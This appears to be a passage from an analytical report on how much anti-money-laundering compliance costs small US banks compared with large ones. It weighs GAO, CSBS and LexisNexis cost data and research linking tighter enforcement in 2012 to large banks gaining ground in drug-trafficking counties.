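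One community bank in GAO's study used a consulting service as needed and paid about $3,750 a year for the AML part of the contract, far less than a salary. But outsourcing doesn't reduce F to zero, because the bank remains responsible for its programme and has to choose and oversee the vendor. The OCC proposed guidance in September 2026 that would match this oversight more closely to the actual risk, according to the news site Newsroom America.

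The effect of AI-based monitoring depends on how vendors price it. Suppose a system costs $50,000 a year and halves v to 0.25 percent. It would pay for itself only at banks with operating expenses above $20 million. The large hypothetical bank would buy it and cut its burden to about 0.25 percent, while the small one would stay at 2.0 percent. If a vendor instead charged 0.1 percent of operating expenses with no minimum, both banks would save 0.15 percentage points, and the gap between them would remain 1.5 points.

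AI would have to lower F to narrow that gap. It might, since reading new rules and updating written policies are mostly work with text, but a bank would still need a responsible officer and an independent test. Siems argues that the up-front cost of AI-driven monitoring is often prohibitive for smaller banks, but gives no figures and leaves the effect of AI on their compliance work to future research. He suggests a shared cloud-based compliance system, run by a regulator or a cooperative, which would spread the up-front cost over many banks. For now, small banks may have to wait for their core providers. The small banks that spoke to the OCC almost unanimously doubted that these providers would supply what they needed in time, particularly in areas such as AI.

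### What the model predicts

An extra customer adds to a bank's variable cost but not to F. In a competitive market, banks can pass on variable costs that their competitors also have, but a small bank will find it hard to charge more to cover its higher fixed cost per customer. It would have to accept lower profits, unless its customers have few alternatives. Ten of the 11 banks in GAO's study charged no separate AML fees. The other charged money services businesses a monthly fee, partly to cover visits to their premises, which are a variable cost. Some banks said their general fees and interest rates took account of overheads, so customers may pay part of F indirectly.

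The model also predicts fewer new banks, because a new bank has to pay the fixed cost F before it has much business. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, said in November 2026 that almost half of community banks had closed since the financial crisis and almost no new ones had opened, according to Newsroom America's *OCC's Gould Vows to 'Double Down' on Deregulation* (2026). But he said the OCC had approved 28 charter applications in the previous two years. New banks still needed a full AML programme then, so its fixed cost can't have been the only barrier.

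The smallest banks should find mergers attractive, although the compliance saving is hardly enough to justify one by itself. Two banks like the small invented one would together pay $80,000 if separate and $50,000 if merged, a saving of $30,000, or 0.75 percent of the merged bank's operating expenses. The saving would be the same if a very large bank bought one of them, so the model doesn't predict who the buyer will be. In an older article, *The surprising truth about community bank consolidation*, Feldman reported that higher regulatory costs had not yet pushed consolidation above its historical pattern. Banks just below a step might also avoid growing. Research cited by Siems found similar behavior near the asset thresholds at which extra rules apply.

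The model would be wrong, or at least unimportant, if very small and medium-sized banks with similar customers spent the same share of their budgets on compliance. It would also count against the model if new rules cost small banks no more for their size than large ones. The 2018 beneficial-owner rule is one such case. The largest bank in GAO's study spent $3.7 million preparing for it and opened over 36,000 company accounts that year, or about $100 per account. The small credit union, which opened only one such account, spent less than that. By that measure the large bank had no advantage, but this compares only two institutions, and GAO did not assess how well either did the work.

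## How much heavier is the burden on small banks when it is measured?

The best available figures suggest that very small US banks spend roughly three times as large a share of their operating budgets on AML as very large ones. But these figures come from only 11 institutions, and the difference shrinks or disappears by some other measures. Larger surveys also find a heavier burden on small banks, but they cover all banking rules and rely on bankers' own cost estimates.

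### AML costs at 11 banks

GAO chose the 11 banks and credit unions in its study to differ in type, location, size and the number of SARs they filed. They are not a representative sample, so the results can't be generalised to other banks. The study is still the best evidence on the cost of AML compliance alone, because it applied one definition of direct cost to institutions of very different sizes.

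In 2018 the two smallest credit unions, each with less than $50 million in assets, spent about $14,000 and $16,000 on AML compliance. The two largest banks spent about $15 million and $21 million. Compliance accounted for about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest institutions (these two credit unions and a community bank), compared with an average of about 0.6 percent at the three largest banks.

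The money went to different things at different banks:

| Area | Average share of direct AML cost | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Customer due diligence | 29 percent | 15 to 59 percent |
| Reports of suspicious activity and large cash transactions | 28 percent | 6 to 44 percent |
| Compliance programme (controls, testing, training) | 18 percent | 7 to 34 percent |
| Specialised software and general vendors | 17 percent | none at one credit union |
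| Other duties, such as searches and records of transfers | 9 percent | under 1 to 33 percent |

Due diligence was the most expensive compliance duty at five institutions, including the four largest. Suspicious activity reporting was the most expensive at five others, and searching FinCEN's lists by hand was the most expensive at the remaining one. Due diligence cost an average of $15 for each new account, ranging from $5 to $44.

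Software made up a larger share of AML costs at the top of this sample, although it is often given as an example of a cost that favours large banks. One of the smallest credit unions paid about $1,000 for software to verify new customers' identities, or about 8 percent of its AML costs. One of the two largest banks spent about $3.4 million on software, at least 16 percent of its AML costs. The credit union's software did much less, and its employees monitored transactions themselves.

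### Banks of the same size

Two credit unions in the study had between $101 million and $200 million in assets. Credit union A filed 17,691 cash reports and 49 SARs, while credit union B filed three SARs. Multiplying GAO's unit costs by the number of accounts, reports and trained employees gives a total for these four tasks of about $137,000 at credit union A and about $25,000 at credit union B.

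Credit union A spent more than five times as much on the same tasks, although it trained fewer employees (38, compared with 49). That difference is larger than the one between the study's smallest and largest institutions. The highest share of AML costs that any institution spent on cash reporting was about 20 percent, presumably at credit union A. If so, credit union A's AML costs totaled about $265,000, compared with $16,000 or less at the two smallest credit unions.

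The same calculation for suspicious activity reporting shows that cost is only loosely related to an institution's size. The figures below cover staff and outside help for monitoring, investigating and reporting, but not software. The last column gives ranges because GAO published only a range for each institution's assets.

| Institution | Assets | SARs filed | Cost of SAR work | Cost per $1 million of assets |
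|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large bank A | $101 billion or more | 3,712 | $4.9 million | up to $49 |
| Very large bank B | $51–100 billion | 6,757 | $3.4 million | $34–66 |
| Large bank | $1.1–5 billion | 178 | $141,000 | $28–128 |
| Large community bank A | $501–600 million | 9 | $37,000 | $61–73 |
| Large community bank B | $401–500 million | 51 | $16,000 | $32–39 |
| Large credit union A | $101–200 million | 49 | $57,000 | $286–567 |
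| Large credit union B | $101–200 million | 3 | $18,000 | $88–175 |
| Small community bank A | $101–200 million | 10 | $8,000 | $40–79 |
| Small community bank B | $101–200 million | 2 | $36,000 | $178–352 |
| Small credit union A | $50 million or less | 3 | $6,000 | at least $119 |
| Small credit union B | $50 million or less | 1 | $900 | at least $18 |

The four highest figures all belong to institutions with no more than $200 million in assets, which fits the small banks' complaint. But small community bank A spent about as much for its size as very large bank B, and small credit union B may have spent less than either. The table also leaves out most of what large banks spend to automate this work, so it probably understates their costs.

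A few cases can matter a lot at a small bank. Small community bank B's two SARs concerned possible fraud against older customers, and each took about 80 hours to investigate and report. At large community bank B, most SARs were about customers splitting up cash deposits, and each took less than two hours. At $100 an hour, though, small community bank B's 160 hours would account for only $16,000 of its $36,000. The rest was presumably for monitoring, which it did without specialised software.

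### Does a fixed cost explain the difference?

If small banks pay more for their size because part of the cost is fixed, these figures give a rough estimate of the fixed part. The two smallest credit unions spent about 2 percent of their operating expenses on AML, which implies operating expenses of about $700,000 and $800,000. If the 0.6 percent at the largest banks is all variable cost, and small banks have the same variable cost for their size, each credit union's variable cost would be $4,000 to $5,000 a year and its fixed cost about $10,000. That fixed cost would pay someone earning $70,000 a year for about seven weeks.

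At a bank with operating expenses of $4 million, such a fixed cost would raise the burden only from 0.6 to 0.85 percent.

Small community bank B doesn't fit this pattern. Its SAR work cost about $36,000, and no institution in the study spent more than about 44 percent of its AML budget on SARs. Its total AML spending must therefore have been at least $80,000. That total was about 2 percent of its operating expenses, so those expenses were roughly $4 million or more. The model predicts total AML spending of $34,000 for a bank with $4 million in operating expenses, which is less than this bank spent on SARs alone.

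The burden was about the same at two credit unions with operating expenses of under $1 million and a community bank about five times as large. If compliance were a single fixed cost, the burden would have fallen sharply over that range. This may be because these three institutions were the only ones in the study without software for monitoring suspicious activity. Manual monitoring takes more staff time as transactions increase, so the cost may stay near 2 percent of expenses until a bank is large enough to automate. The community bank may also have had riskier customers, and three institutions are too few to tell.

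The dollar amounts are modest for the smallest institutions. If the two credit unions had spent 0.6 percent of their operating expenses on compliance instead of 2 percent, each would have saved about $10,000 a year. Small community bank B would have saved at least $56,000, which is almost 4 percent of the profit of a bank that earns 1 percent on $150 million in assets.

### Other ways to compare the same banks

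The difference is smaller when spending is measured against assets instead of operating expenses. The two smallest credit unions together spent about $30,000 and had less than $100 million in assets, so they spent at least 0.03 percent of assets. The two largest banks together spent $36 million and had at least $152 billion, so they spent at most 0.024 percent. The true difference could be much larger than these limits imply. One credit union spent three times as large a share of its assets as one very large bank did, and four times as large a share of its operating expenses.

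The smallest credit unions did not bear a heavier burden than the largest banks when AML spending is measured per trained employee. The two credit unions trained 21 employees in AML and spent about $1,430 per trained employee on all AML work, while the two largest banks trained 20,607 and spent about $1,750. Small community bank B, however, spent at least $3,000. GAO found that a significant majority of staff received training at every institution, so trained employees are a reasonable substitute for total staff, although the large banks may have trained a smaller proportion.

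The results differ because large banks spend far more on everything else. If the two largest each spent 0.6 percent of operating expenses on AML, their total operating expenses came to about $290,000 per trained employee, compared with about $71,000 at the credit unions. A large bank pays for advertising, lawyers, expensive premises and large computer systems, so AML makes up a smaller share of its expenses.

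Dividing compliance costs by operating expenses is the best way to judge whether a small bank can afford compliance, but it is less useful for telling whether the bank handles compliance less efficiently than a large one.

### Why LexisNexis finds a much larger difference

LexisNexis's first US survey also covered 2018 and found a far larger difference. It put AML costs at 0.83 percent of assets for smaller firms and 0.08 percent for larger ones, a ratio of about ten to one.

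At LexisNexis's figure of 0.83 percent, a bank with $50 million in assets would pay $415,000 a year. The two credit unions below that size in GAO's study paid $14,000 and $16,000, and $415,000 would have been more than half their operating expenses. Credit union A, with its thousands of cash reports, probably spent between 0.13 and 0.26 percent of assets. For large banks, LexisNexis's figure of 0.08 percent comes to about $81 million on $101 billion in assets, almost four times the most any bank in GAO's study spent. LexisNexis's figures are higher than GAO's for both small and large firms, but the gap is widest for small ones, which accounts for most of LexisNexis's ten-to-one ratio.

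Part of the explanation is that LexisNexis counts firms with less than $10 billion in assets as small, which includes banks up to 200 times as large as a $50 million credit union. Its small firms also include investment firms and asset managers. A firm that manages other people's money can have many customers to check but few assets of its own, so its compliance cost would look very high as a share of assets. LexisNexis also counted sanctions screening and a wider range of business expenses.

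The 0.83 percent figure also can't be an asset-weighted average for all smaller US firms. LexisNexis attributed about $12.3 billion of its $25.3 billion total to firms with less than $10 billion in assets. If that were 0.83 percent of their assets, they would hold about $1.5 trillion, but US banks of that size alone held well over $2 trillion. The figure is more likely either an upper value or an average of each firm's own percentage, which a few firms with high costs and few assets could raise a great deal. It shouldn't be used to estimate a typical small bank's compliance costs.

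### Before and after a change in the law

Another way to measure the burden, without asking bankers what they spend, is to track banks as AML rules become stricter, as they did under the USA PATRIOT Act. According to Siems's summary, Cyree followed the holding companies of banks with assets under $5 billion, quarter by quarter, from 1991 to 2014. He found modest cost increases after the PATRIOT Act but a much heavier burden after the Dodd-Frank Act, the broad banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. After Dodd-Frank, loans per employee and pretax return on assets fell, while staff numbers and salary costs rose.

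This suggests that AML rules were not the main reason small banks' compliance costs grew over the period. However, the data include no very large banks, so they are of little use for comparing small banks with large ones. Each law also applied to the whole industry at about the same time, so other changes in those years, such as in interest rates or technology, could account for part of the result.

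### Surveys of all compliance costs

Much larger samples exist for compliance as a whole. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state regulators, surveys community banks every year on what share of their spending on personnel, data processing, legal services, accounting and auditing, and consulting is due to regulatory compliance.

Siems, the association's chief economist, matched the answers from 2015 to 2024 to the banks' financial reports. Between 370 and 606 banks answered each year, or 9 to 12 percent of US commercial banks. He divided each year's respondents into four equal groups by assets and compared the smallest quarter with the largest. In 2024 the smallest quarter had less than $188 million in assets and the largest had more than $922 million. The ten-year averages, calculated from his annual figures, are as follows:

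| Type of expense | Share due to compliance, smallest quarter | Share due to compliance, largest quarter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 13.2 percent | 7.8 percent | 1.7 |
| Data processing | 19.8 percent | 12.2 percent | 1.6 |
| Legal | 21.9 percent | 19.0 percent | 1.2 |
| Accounting and auditing | 45.2 percent | 32.9 percent | 1.4 |
| Consulting | 55.2 percent | 26.4 percent | 2.1 |

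The smallest banks reported a higher share for every type of expense in every year. The difference was statistically significant at the 1 percent level in all ten years for personnel, data processing and consulting. For accounting, it was significant at that level in eight years and at a weaker level in the other two.

Consulting has the widest gap, but that gap is also the easiest to misread. The percentages measure the share of a bank's consulting budget that goes to compliance, regardless of the budget's size. A small bank that hires one consultant a year, to check its compliance, would report 100 percent. A larger bank that spends ten times as much on compliance advice would report a much lower percentage if it also hires consultants for marketing and acquisitions.

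Personnel expenses are a better guide to the overall burden because they made up 58 percent of compliance spending (CSBS, 2025), even though compliance took a smaller share of them than of any other type of expense. The overall burden is therefore probably about 1.7 times as heavy on the smallest quarter of banks as on the largest.

That ratio is smaller than in the 11-bank study, as one would expect with banks closer in size. A bank with $1 billion in assets is in the largest quarter here, and no bank in the survey is close to the size of a national bank. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* used an earlier round of survey data and compared groups further apart in size. Compliance took 8.7 percent of noninterest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets and 2.9 percent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion, a ratio of three to one.

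The personnel figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the cost is fixed. Suppose a typical bank in the largest quarter has ten times the payroll of one in the smallest. For compliance's share of payroll to fall from 13.2 to 7.8 percent, fixed costs would have to be 6.0 percent of the small bank's payroll, and variable costs 7.2 percent of payroll at both banks. A little under half of the small bank's compliance payroll would then be fixed. At a small bank with a payroll of $2 million, the fixed part would be $120,000 a year for compliance of every kind.

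The personnel gap seems to have narrowed, from an average of 6.4 percentage points in 2015 to 2019 to 4.5 points in 2020 to 2024, mainly because the smallest banks reported lower shares. The data processing gap also narrowed, from 8.5 to 6.6 points, but the accounting gap widened from 10.6 to 14.0. Different banks answered each year, and the size limits for each quarter of banks rose over time, so these changes may not reflect what happened at any particular bank.

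The comparison also doesn't adjust for the kinds of loans the banks make. Loans for farm production were worth 50 to 79 percent of capital at the smallest banks, depending on the year, and 10 to 24 percent at the largest. The larger banks lent far more against commercial property. If complying with regulation takes more work for some kinds of lending than for others, part of the difference would come from the banks' mix of loans and not from their size.

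### How much of this is AML?

In 2025 CSBS also asked banks which rules caused their compliance costs. The average bank attributed 24.9 percent to money-laundering rules. Only safety and soundness rules, which are meant to keep banks solvent, accounted for more, at 27.2 percent. Consumer protection rules accounted for 22.5 percent.

The published figure is a simple average of the answers, so a bank with $50 million in assets counts as much as one with $5 billion, and it isn't broken down by bank size. But if AML makes up about a quarter of compliance costs at banks of all sizes, the St. Louis Fed's figures imply that AML costs are about 2.2 percent of noninterest expenses at banks with under $100 million in assets and 0.7 percent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion.

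These shares are close to the 2 percent and 0.6 percent that GAO found using a completely different method. Some of the agreement is probably luck, because the shares come from surveys about ten years apart and the banks in the second group are much smaller than the very large banks in the 11-bank study. Still, two independent methods give about 2 percent for the smallest banks, which makes that figure more believable than if it came from three institutions alone.

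Under the same assumption, AML would take about 3.3 percent of payroll at the smallest quarter of community banks and 1.9 percent at the largest quarter. If AML is no more of a fixed cost than other kinds of compliance, the fixed part would cost the example small bank, with its $2 million payroll, about $30,000 a year. That is three times the estimate for the two tiny credit unions.

### Can bankers' own estimates be trusted?

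Siems and Ross acknowledge in *Too Small to Scale* that perception may affect the answers. One banker may classify as compliance what another calls operations. A loan officer who checks a borrower's income is following a rule but would want to know it anyway, so how much of that time counts as compliance depends on who answers.

Bankers also have a reason to give high estimates. Regulators and members of Congress read the survey, and Siems and Ross use the results to argue for lighter rules for small banks. Banks that feel overburdened may also be more willing to take part. The 2025 survey had 268 respondents, all self-selected, and 62 of them were in Texas.

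Exaggeration would create a false gap between small and large banks only if small banks exaggerated by a larger proportion. This is possible because compliance at a small bank is often part of several people's jobs, so the banker has to guess how much of their time it takes. A larger bank has a compliance department with a budget the banker can look up, but that number may be too low. Mark Packard of Central Bank in Provo, Utah, which has four full-time compliance employees and one part-time, told CSBS that his figures left out the time customer service staff spend checking know-your-customer forms. If small banks guess high and larger ones leave out the time of staff in other departments, the survey will overstate the gap. But a small bank could just as well forget the hours people spend on compliance between other tasks, which would have the opposite effect.

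Some evidence suggests that the answers reflect more than bankers' mood. The share of respondents who called regulation an extremely or very important risk fell by 13 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, to 75 percent, as bankers came to expect lighter rules. If bankers were mainly using the cost question to complain, the cost shares they reported would probably have fallen too, but these showed no substantial change from earlier trends. Regulation was not among the top two external risks in CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026) either, so that survey's cost figures would be a further test.

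The 11-bank study also relied on information from the banks, but collected it for particular tasks. It is easier to estimate how long one cash report takes (19 minutes on average) than what percentage of payroll goes to compliance. However, the task-based method leaves out time spent on anything other than the listed tasks.

Self-reporting makes the exact percentages doubtful, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that the gap exists. A gap appears in every year of the survey and in the study with questions about individual tasks. Its size is much less certain, especially for AML alone.

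### Do banks that spend less comply worse?

If large banks spent less for their size because they neglected compliance, the gap would be weak evidence of economies of scale. The management ratings in *Scale Matters* showed no sign of such neglect, but they did not cover AML separately.

GAO did not assess the quality of the 11 programmes, and the absence of recent formal enforcement actions rules out only the worst failures. Its cost figures don't measure quality either. One community bank with about half a billion dollars in assets filed 51 SARs, while a slightly larger one filed nine and spent more than twice as much on the work. These figures don't show whether the second bank had more honest customers, looked harder at each case or missed a lot of suspicious activity.

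Federal banking agencies cited about 23 percent of the banks they supervised for BSA violations in each fiscal year from 2015 to 2018, although only a small proportion of the violations involved weaknesses in the compliance programme itself. The published figure is not broken down by bank size or compliance cost, so we cannot tell from it whether cheaper programmes fail more often.

A survey that the FDIC proposed in January 2026 may provide better data. The agency would ask insured banks what they spend on AML compliance and use the answers to help decide which rules to relax, according to Orrick's *FDIC requests comments on proposed survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026). The first question in the draft covers direct costs in 2024 and defines them much as the 11-bank study did, so with enough answers the survey could show whether the 2 percent and 0.6 percent figures hold for the industry.

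The FDIC's survey could also help show whether the banks that spend least on compliance are the ones that break the rules, since the FDIC examines many of the same banks and could compare their costs with its findings. To do that, it would need to know which bank gave which answer. The FDIC said it would keep responses confidential and share them only in aggregated form. Kim and Abele, commenting for the Bank Policy Institute and the Clearing House Association, asked it to keep them anonymous as well. Anonymity might make banks more candid about their costs, but it would prevent the FDIC from making that comparison.

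## Have compliance costs helped large banks replace small ones?

Compliance costs have probably helped large banks replace small ones to some extent, but the measured effect is small compared with the fall in the number of US banks. The best available evidence is that after AML enforcement tightened in 2012, small banks withdrew from some counties with a lot of drug trafficking, and large banks took over much of their business. This doesn't explain why thousands of banks have merged, and the evidence can't fully separate the effect of AML rules from that of other changes that favoured large banks in cities.

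### How many banks are left

The FDIC insured about 17,900 banks and savings institutions in 1984 and about 8,500 at the end of 2007. The number fell 3.4 percent in 2025, from 4,487 to 4,336, according to FRED's *Income and Expense* (2026), a page of the St. Louis Fed's economic database. It fell another 3.0 percent in the first nine months of 2026, to 4,238 in the second quarter (FDIC (2026)) and 4,205 in the third (EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion* (2026)).

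Most banks that disappear merge with another bank. In the last quarter of 2025, 36 merged, four sold themselves to institutions that the FDIC doesn't insure, two closed voluntarily and none failed, according to TCM Bank's *Community bank net income decreases in Q4 but is up in 2025*. Only one new bank opened. Failures remain rare, although a Philadelphia savings bank that failed in August 2026 was the fifth that year, the most since 2023, according to Sanneh's *Fifth bank fails in 2026 as drip of small-bank closures continues* (2026).

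Community banks make up 90 percent of insured institutions, according to the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile* for the end of 2025. They accounted for 97 percent of the decline in the number of banks over two decades, according to a Federal Reserve official's 2018 speech cited in *The Weight of Compliance* by Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume. This is weaker evidence against small banks' prospects than it seems, because a 2005 FDIC article put community banks at 94 percent of all banks. They would have accounted for about 94 percent of the decline if banks had disappeared at random.

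### Other reasons for the decline

Some of the decline came from a change in branching law. Until the 1990s, most banks could not freely open branches in other states, so a company that wanted to operate in five states often had to own five banks. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 allowed such a company to merge its banks into one, which reduced the number of banks by four but left customers with the same owner.

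Low interest rates are another possible cause, but they can't be the main cause of the recent decline. Small banks earn most of their income from the gap between the interest they charge borrowers and the interest they pay depositors, and very low rates narrowed that gap for much of the period from 2008 to 2021. In September 2026 the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds reached 5.29 percent, according to EconoTimes, yet banks were disappearing at least as fast as before.

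Succession is another reason small banks are sold, because many belong to a family or a few local shareholders. When the owner retires and nobody wants to take over, a sale is the simplest way to turn the shares into money.

The effect of technology is harder to separate from that of compliance. A mobile banking app costs about as much to set up for 5,000 customers as for 50,000, so like a fixed compliance cost, it gives small banks a reason to merge. In Bank Director's *2026 Bank M&A Survey* (2025), 61 percent of bank leaders named funding costs as an obstacle to profitability, more than named regulatory compliance. Forty-eight percent were concerned about technology costs and 45 percent about pay.

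The number of banks also falls faster when no new ones open. Siems and Ross write that the decline in community banks accelerated after 2010 and that regulation contributed significantly, although it was "not the only culprit". The total number of banks fell by about 3.2 percent a year from 1984 to 2007 and about 3.7 percent a year from 2007 to 2025. But in a typical year before the financial crisis, well over 100 new banks opened, more than 1 percent of the total, partly replacing those that left. Existing banks were therefore leaving at least as fast before the crisis as after it. This fits Feldman's earlier finding that higher regulatory costs had not pushed consolidation above its historical pattern.

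Regulation could still have discouraged people from starting banks. Adams and Gramlich, two Federal Reserve economists, estimated in 2014 that at least three-quarters of the fall in new banks would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy made banking less profitable. AML accounts for only about a quarter of community banks' compliance costs, so its part in the national decline is probably small.

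### What changed in 2012

National totals can't isolate the effect of AML rules because so much else changed at the same time. Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume instead compare places where tighter enforcement should have mattered more with places where it should have mattered less.

They date the tightening to 2012. That November, regulators revoked First Bank of Delaware's charter over AML failures. In December, HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion, or 8.7 percent of its previous year's pre-tax profit. FinCEN set up a separate enforcement division, and regulators began to demand that firms admit wrongdoing when they settled. About half of AML enforcement actions from 2002 to 2011 included a fine, compared with roughly 90 percent from 2012 to 2015. Large banks reacted by hiring, and by 2013 JPMorgan had added 4,000 compliance employees and HSBC 3,000.

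Regulators became stricter with every bank in the country, but a bank in a county with more drug money has more alerts to investigate and more to fear from an examiner. Ağca and colleagues identified such counties using a federal list of High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas. Congress created the programme in 1988 to help local police, so a county's banking did not affect whether it was listed. The listed counties ("exposed" counties below) made up about 17 percent of all counties in 2012. They had 53 percent of bank branches but accounted for 74 percent of SARs that year, and 78 to 80 percent in each of the next three years.

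The branch data come from the FDIC for 2010 to 2016 and cover about 85,800 branches a year and close to 8,000 banks. A bank counts as large if it is in the top 1 percent by deposits and has at least 100 branches. At most about 80 banks can meet that test, so the "small" banks include regional banks with billions of dollars in assets.

### The three-way comparison

The researchers estimate an equation of this form for each bank in each county and year:

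y = β₁(Post × Exposed) + β₂(Post × Large) + β₃(Post × Exposed × Large) + fixed effects

Here y measures a bank's branches or deposits in the county, and Post marks the years from 2013 onward. The fixed effects remove permanent differences, such as some counties always having more branches than others. β₁ measures how much small banks' presence changed in exposed counties compared with other counties. β₁ + β₃ measures the same change for large banks, so β₃ is how much better large banks did than small ones.

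Suppose small banks' branches fall by 5 percent in exposed counties and 2 percent elsewhere, while large banks' branches grow by 4 percent in exposed counties and 1 percent elsewhere. Then β₁, the difference between exposed and other counties for small banks, is about −3 percentage points. The same difference for large banks is about +3 points, so β₃, the gap between the two, is about 6 points. But β₃ would also be about 6 points if small banks had lost 6 percent of their branches in exposed counties and none elsewhere, and large banks had not grown at all, so a large β₃ doesn't prove that large banks expanded.

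The main estimates are as follows:

| Comparison | Branches, small banks (β₁) | Branches, extra for large banks (β₃) | Deposits, small banks (β₁) | Deposits, extra for large banks (β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −0.028 | +0.035 | −0.392 | +0.676 |
| Each bank against itself in the same county | −0.026 | +0.058 | −0.323 | +0.669 |
| Also removing each bank's and each county's own trend | no estimate | +0.033 | no estimate | +0.331 |

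All of these are statistically significant at the 5 percent level or better. The strictest comparison gives no separate figure for small banks, because it controls for everything that affected a county's banks as a group.

The total number of branches changed about as much in exposed counties as elsewhere (the estimates are 0.003 and 0.004, neither significant). Total deposits grew 2.0 to 2.6 percent more in exposed counties. Large banks' share of branches followed a similar path in both groups of counties from 2006 to 2012 and diverged only afterwards.

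### How large is the shift?

The researchers measured branches and deposits with the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(y + √(y² + 1)), which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but is also defined at zero. This lets them include banks with no branches left in a county, but it also makes a complete exit count as an enormous fall in deposits. The deposit figure of −0.392 therefore should not be read as a loss of more than 30 percent of small banks' deposits.

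The median observation in their data is a bank with one branch in the county, which has a branch measure of 0.88 and a deposit measure of 11.27. Both drop to zero if the bank leaves. In the second comparison, the branch estimate of −0.026 is 3.0 percent of 0.88 in size, and the deposit estimate of −0.323 is 2.9 percent of 11.27. Both results therefore match what would happen if exposed counties had lost about three more of every 100 small banks than other counties had, and the remaining banks had carried on as before.

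Another version of the test uses a measure of relative change that is better suited to entry and exit. On that measure, small banks lost about 4 to 5 percent of their deposits and 5 to 6 percent of their branches in exposed counties, relative to other counties.

The growth of large banks is less certain than the decline of small ones. Large banks' branches increased by less than 1 percent in the basic comparison (−0.028 + 0.035) and by about 3 percent in the second. Their deposits grew more clearly, by about 3 to 5 percent on the relative-change measure.

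Ağca and colleagues also tried drawing the line between small and large banks at $1 billion in assets. The extra effect for large banks then almost tripled in the strictest comparison, to 0.094 for branches and 0.936 for deposits. This suggests that medium-sized banks responded more like the largest banks than like the smallest, as one would expect if much of the compliance cost is fixed.

The number of insured institutions fell by about a sixth between 2012 and 2016, but these results don't link that fall to AML. Other banks acquired branches at similar rates in exposed and other counties, and the pattern for branches of failed banks was also similar. The two groups of counties differed in where the remaining banks did business.

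Comparing counties would also miss any loss of small banks that stricter enforcement caused equally in every county. The shift of a few percent is only the additional effect in exposed counties, so the national effect could be larger.

### Drug-trafficking areas are often cities

The most serious doubt arises because the exposed counties are typically about six times as populous as the others, and richer and better educated. Large banks had reasons unrelated to AML to concentrate on cities after 2012. For example, if they closed rural branches as customers moved to mobile banking but kept their city branches, the data would look much the same.

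The researchers adjusted for each county's 2011 population, income and unemployment, and for federal spending on drug enforcement. Their strictest comparison also removes the effects of each bank's nationwide growth and of anything that affected all banks in a county equally. Neither of these would remove the effect of large banks in particular shifting from rural counties to urban ones.

Other checks address it more directly. When the researchers compared exposed counties only with their neighbours, small banks still lost ground, with estimates of −0.040 to −0.043 for branches. The results also held when they left out the places where house prices had risen fastest, which large banks might have preferred anyway.

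The results are weaker in a matched sample, which compares 264 exposed counties with 543 others in the same states that had similar income, population and education. The estimated fall in small banks' deposits is about half as large as in the full sample, or less, and neither it nor the fall in branches is statistically significant. Large banks still did better than small ones on deposits, by 0.211 in the strictest comparison, but not significantly better on branches. The matched sample is only a quarter as large, which may partly explain the lack of significance. Still, the result for small banks is weakest in the sample with the most comparable counties.

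Two further checks don't rule out that the study is measuring what happened in cities. The researchers got broadly similar results when they replaced the drug-trafficking list with distance to offices of the Drug Enforcement Administration or the Justice Department, but those offices are in cities too. They also found no effect when they labeled randomly chosen counties as exposed. This makes a statistical fluke less likely, but random counties aren't mostly urban, so it doesn't test whether cities explain the result.

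### Was cost the reason?

Even if AML enforcement caused the shift, compliance cost may not have been the whole reason. The study's direct evidence on cost comes from the CSBS survey of community banks in 2015, three years after the tightening, so it can't show that costs rose. The survey covers all kinds of compliance, and the researchers used only its data on personnel costs, for about 500 banks.

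Among those banks, compliance costs were higher relative to size at smaller banks and at banks with more of their deposits in exposed counties. The extra cost of exposure was smaller at larger banks. If the researchers measured deposits in thousands of dollars, as the FDIC does, the extra cost reaches zero in their equation at about $1.15 billion in deposits. That is consistent with the stronger results from using the $1 billion dividing line.

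The size of the extra cost is much less clear. Ağca and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raises compliance costs by 0.73 percentage points. They multiply that increase, 0.448, by a coefficient of 1.644, but this coefficient describes a bank with almost no deposits, because it leaves out the term that lowers the effect at larger banks. The simpler version of the equation, which averages over banks of all sizes, has a coefficient of 0.176 and gives about 0.08 points, roughly a ninth as much. The units are also doubtful. The average bank's compliance payroll is listed as 0.85, apparently as a percentage of assets. But community banks typically spend less than 2 percent of assets on their entire payroll and attribute only about a tenth of that to compliance, which comes to less than about 0.2 percent of assets.

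The study also cites LexisNexis's ten-to-one ratio between small and large firms, which is probably far too high.

If higher costs pushed small banks out, the least profitable ones should have gone first. The researchers found little evidence of this. Small banks' chances of closing after 2012 hardly depended on their earlier profits, capital or labour costs. This is evidence against cost as the only explanation, although the data don't measure how well each bank was managed.

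Fear of penalties is a plausible alternative explanation. A large fine or the loss of its charter can end a small bank, so its directors may leave a risky area even if the bank can afford the extra compliance work. Many banks told GAO that the fines and stricter enforcement were reasons for cutting back along the border with Mexico, according to Ağca and colleagues. Large banks may have worried less. Some critics argue that they are "too big to jail", because prosecutors hesitate to bring charges that could damage the economy. In 2013 the US attorney general told a Senate committee that the size of some institutions made prosecution difficult.

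The number of SARs from exposed counties rose disproportionately as large banks gained business there. The researchers could not tell whether the large banks were better at detecting laundering, filed more reports to protect themselves, or served more criminals.

### What bankers say about selling

Surveys of bankers appear to be more direct evidence. Banking Exchange reports that 85 percent of bankers in a survey analysed by the St. Louis Fed said regulatory costs were important when they considered an acquisition offer.

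That percentage probably comes from very few respondents. In 2017, 611 banks in 37 states responded to the survey (Federal Reserve and CSBS (2017)), but only 11 percent of them had received an offer, according to Sparks in the ABA Banking Journal. If only those banks answered the question, there were about 67 answers, and about 57 of them called regulatory costs important. A year later, 71 percent rated these costs important or very important.

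The question also let bankers call any number of reasons important. Sparks reported that in the 2017 survey, seven in ten banks that considered an offer also cited their inability to achieve economies of scale. A banker could give both reasons while thinking mainly of technology or pay.

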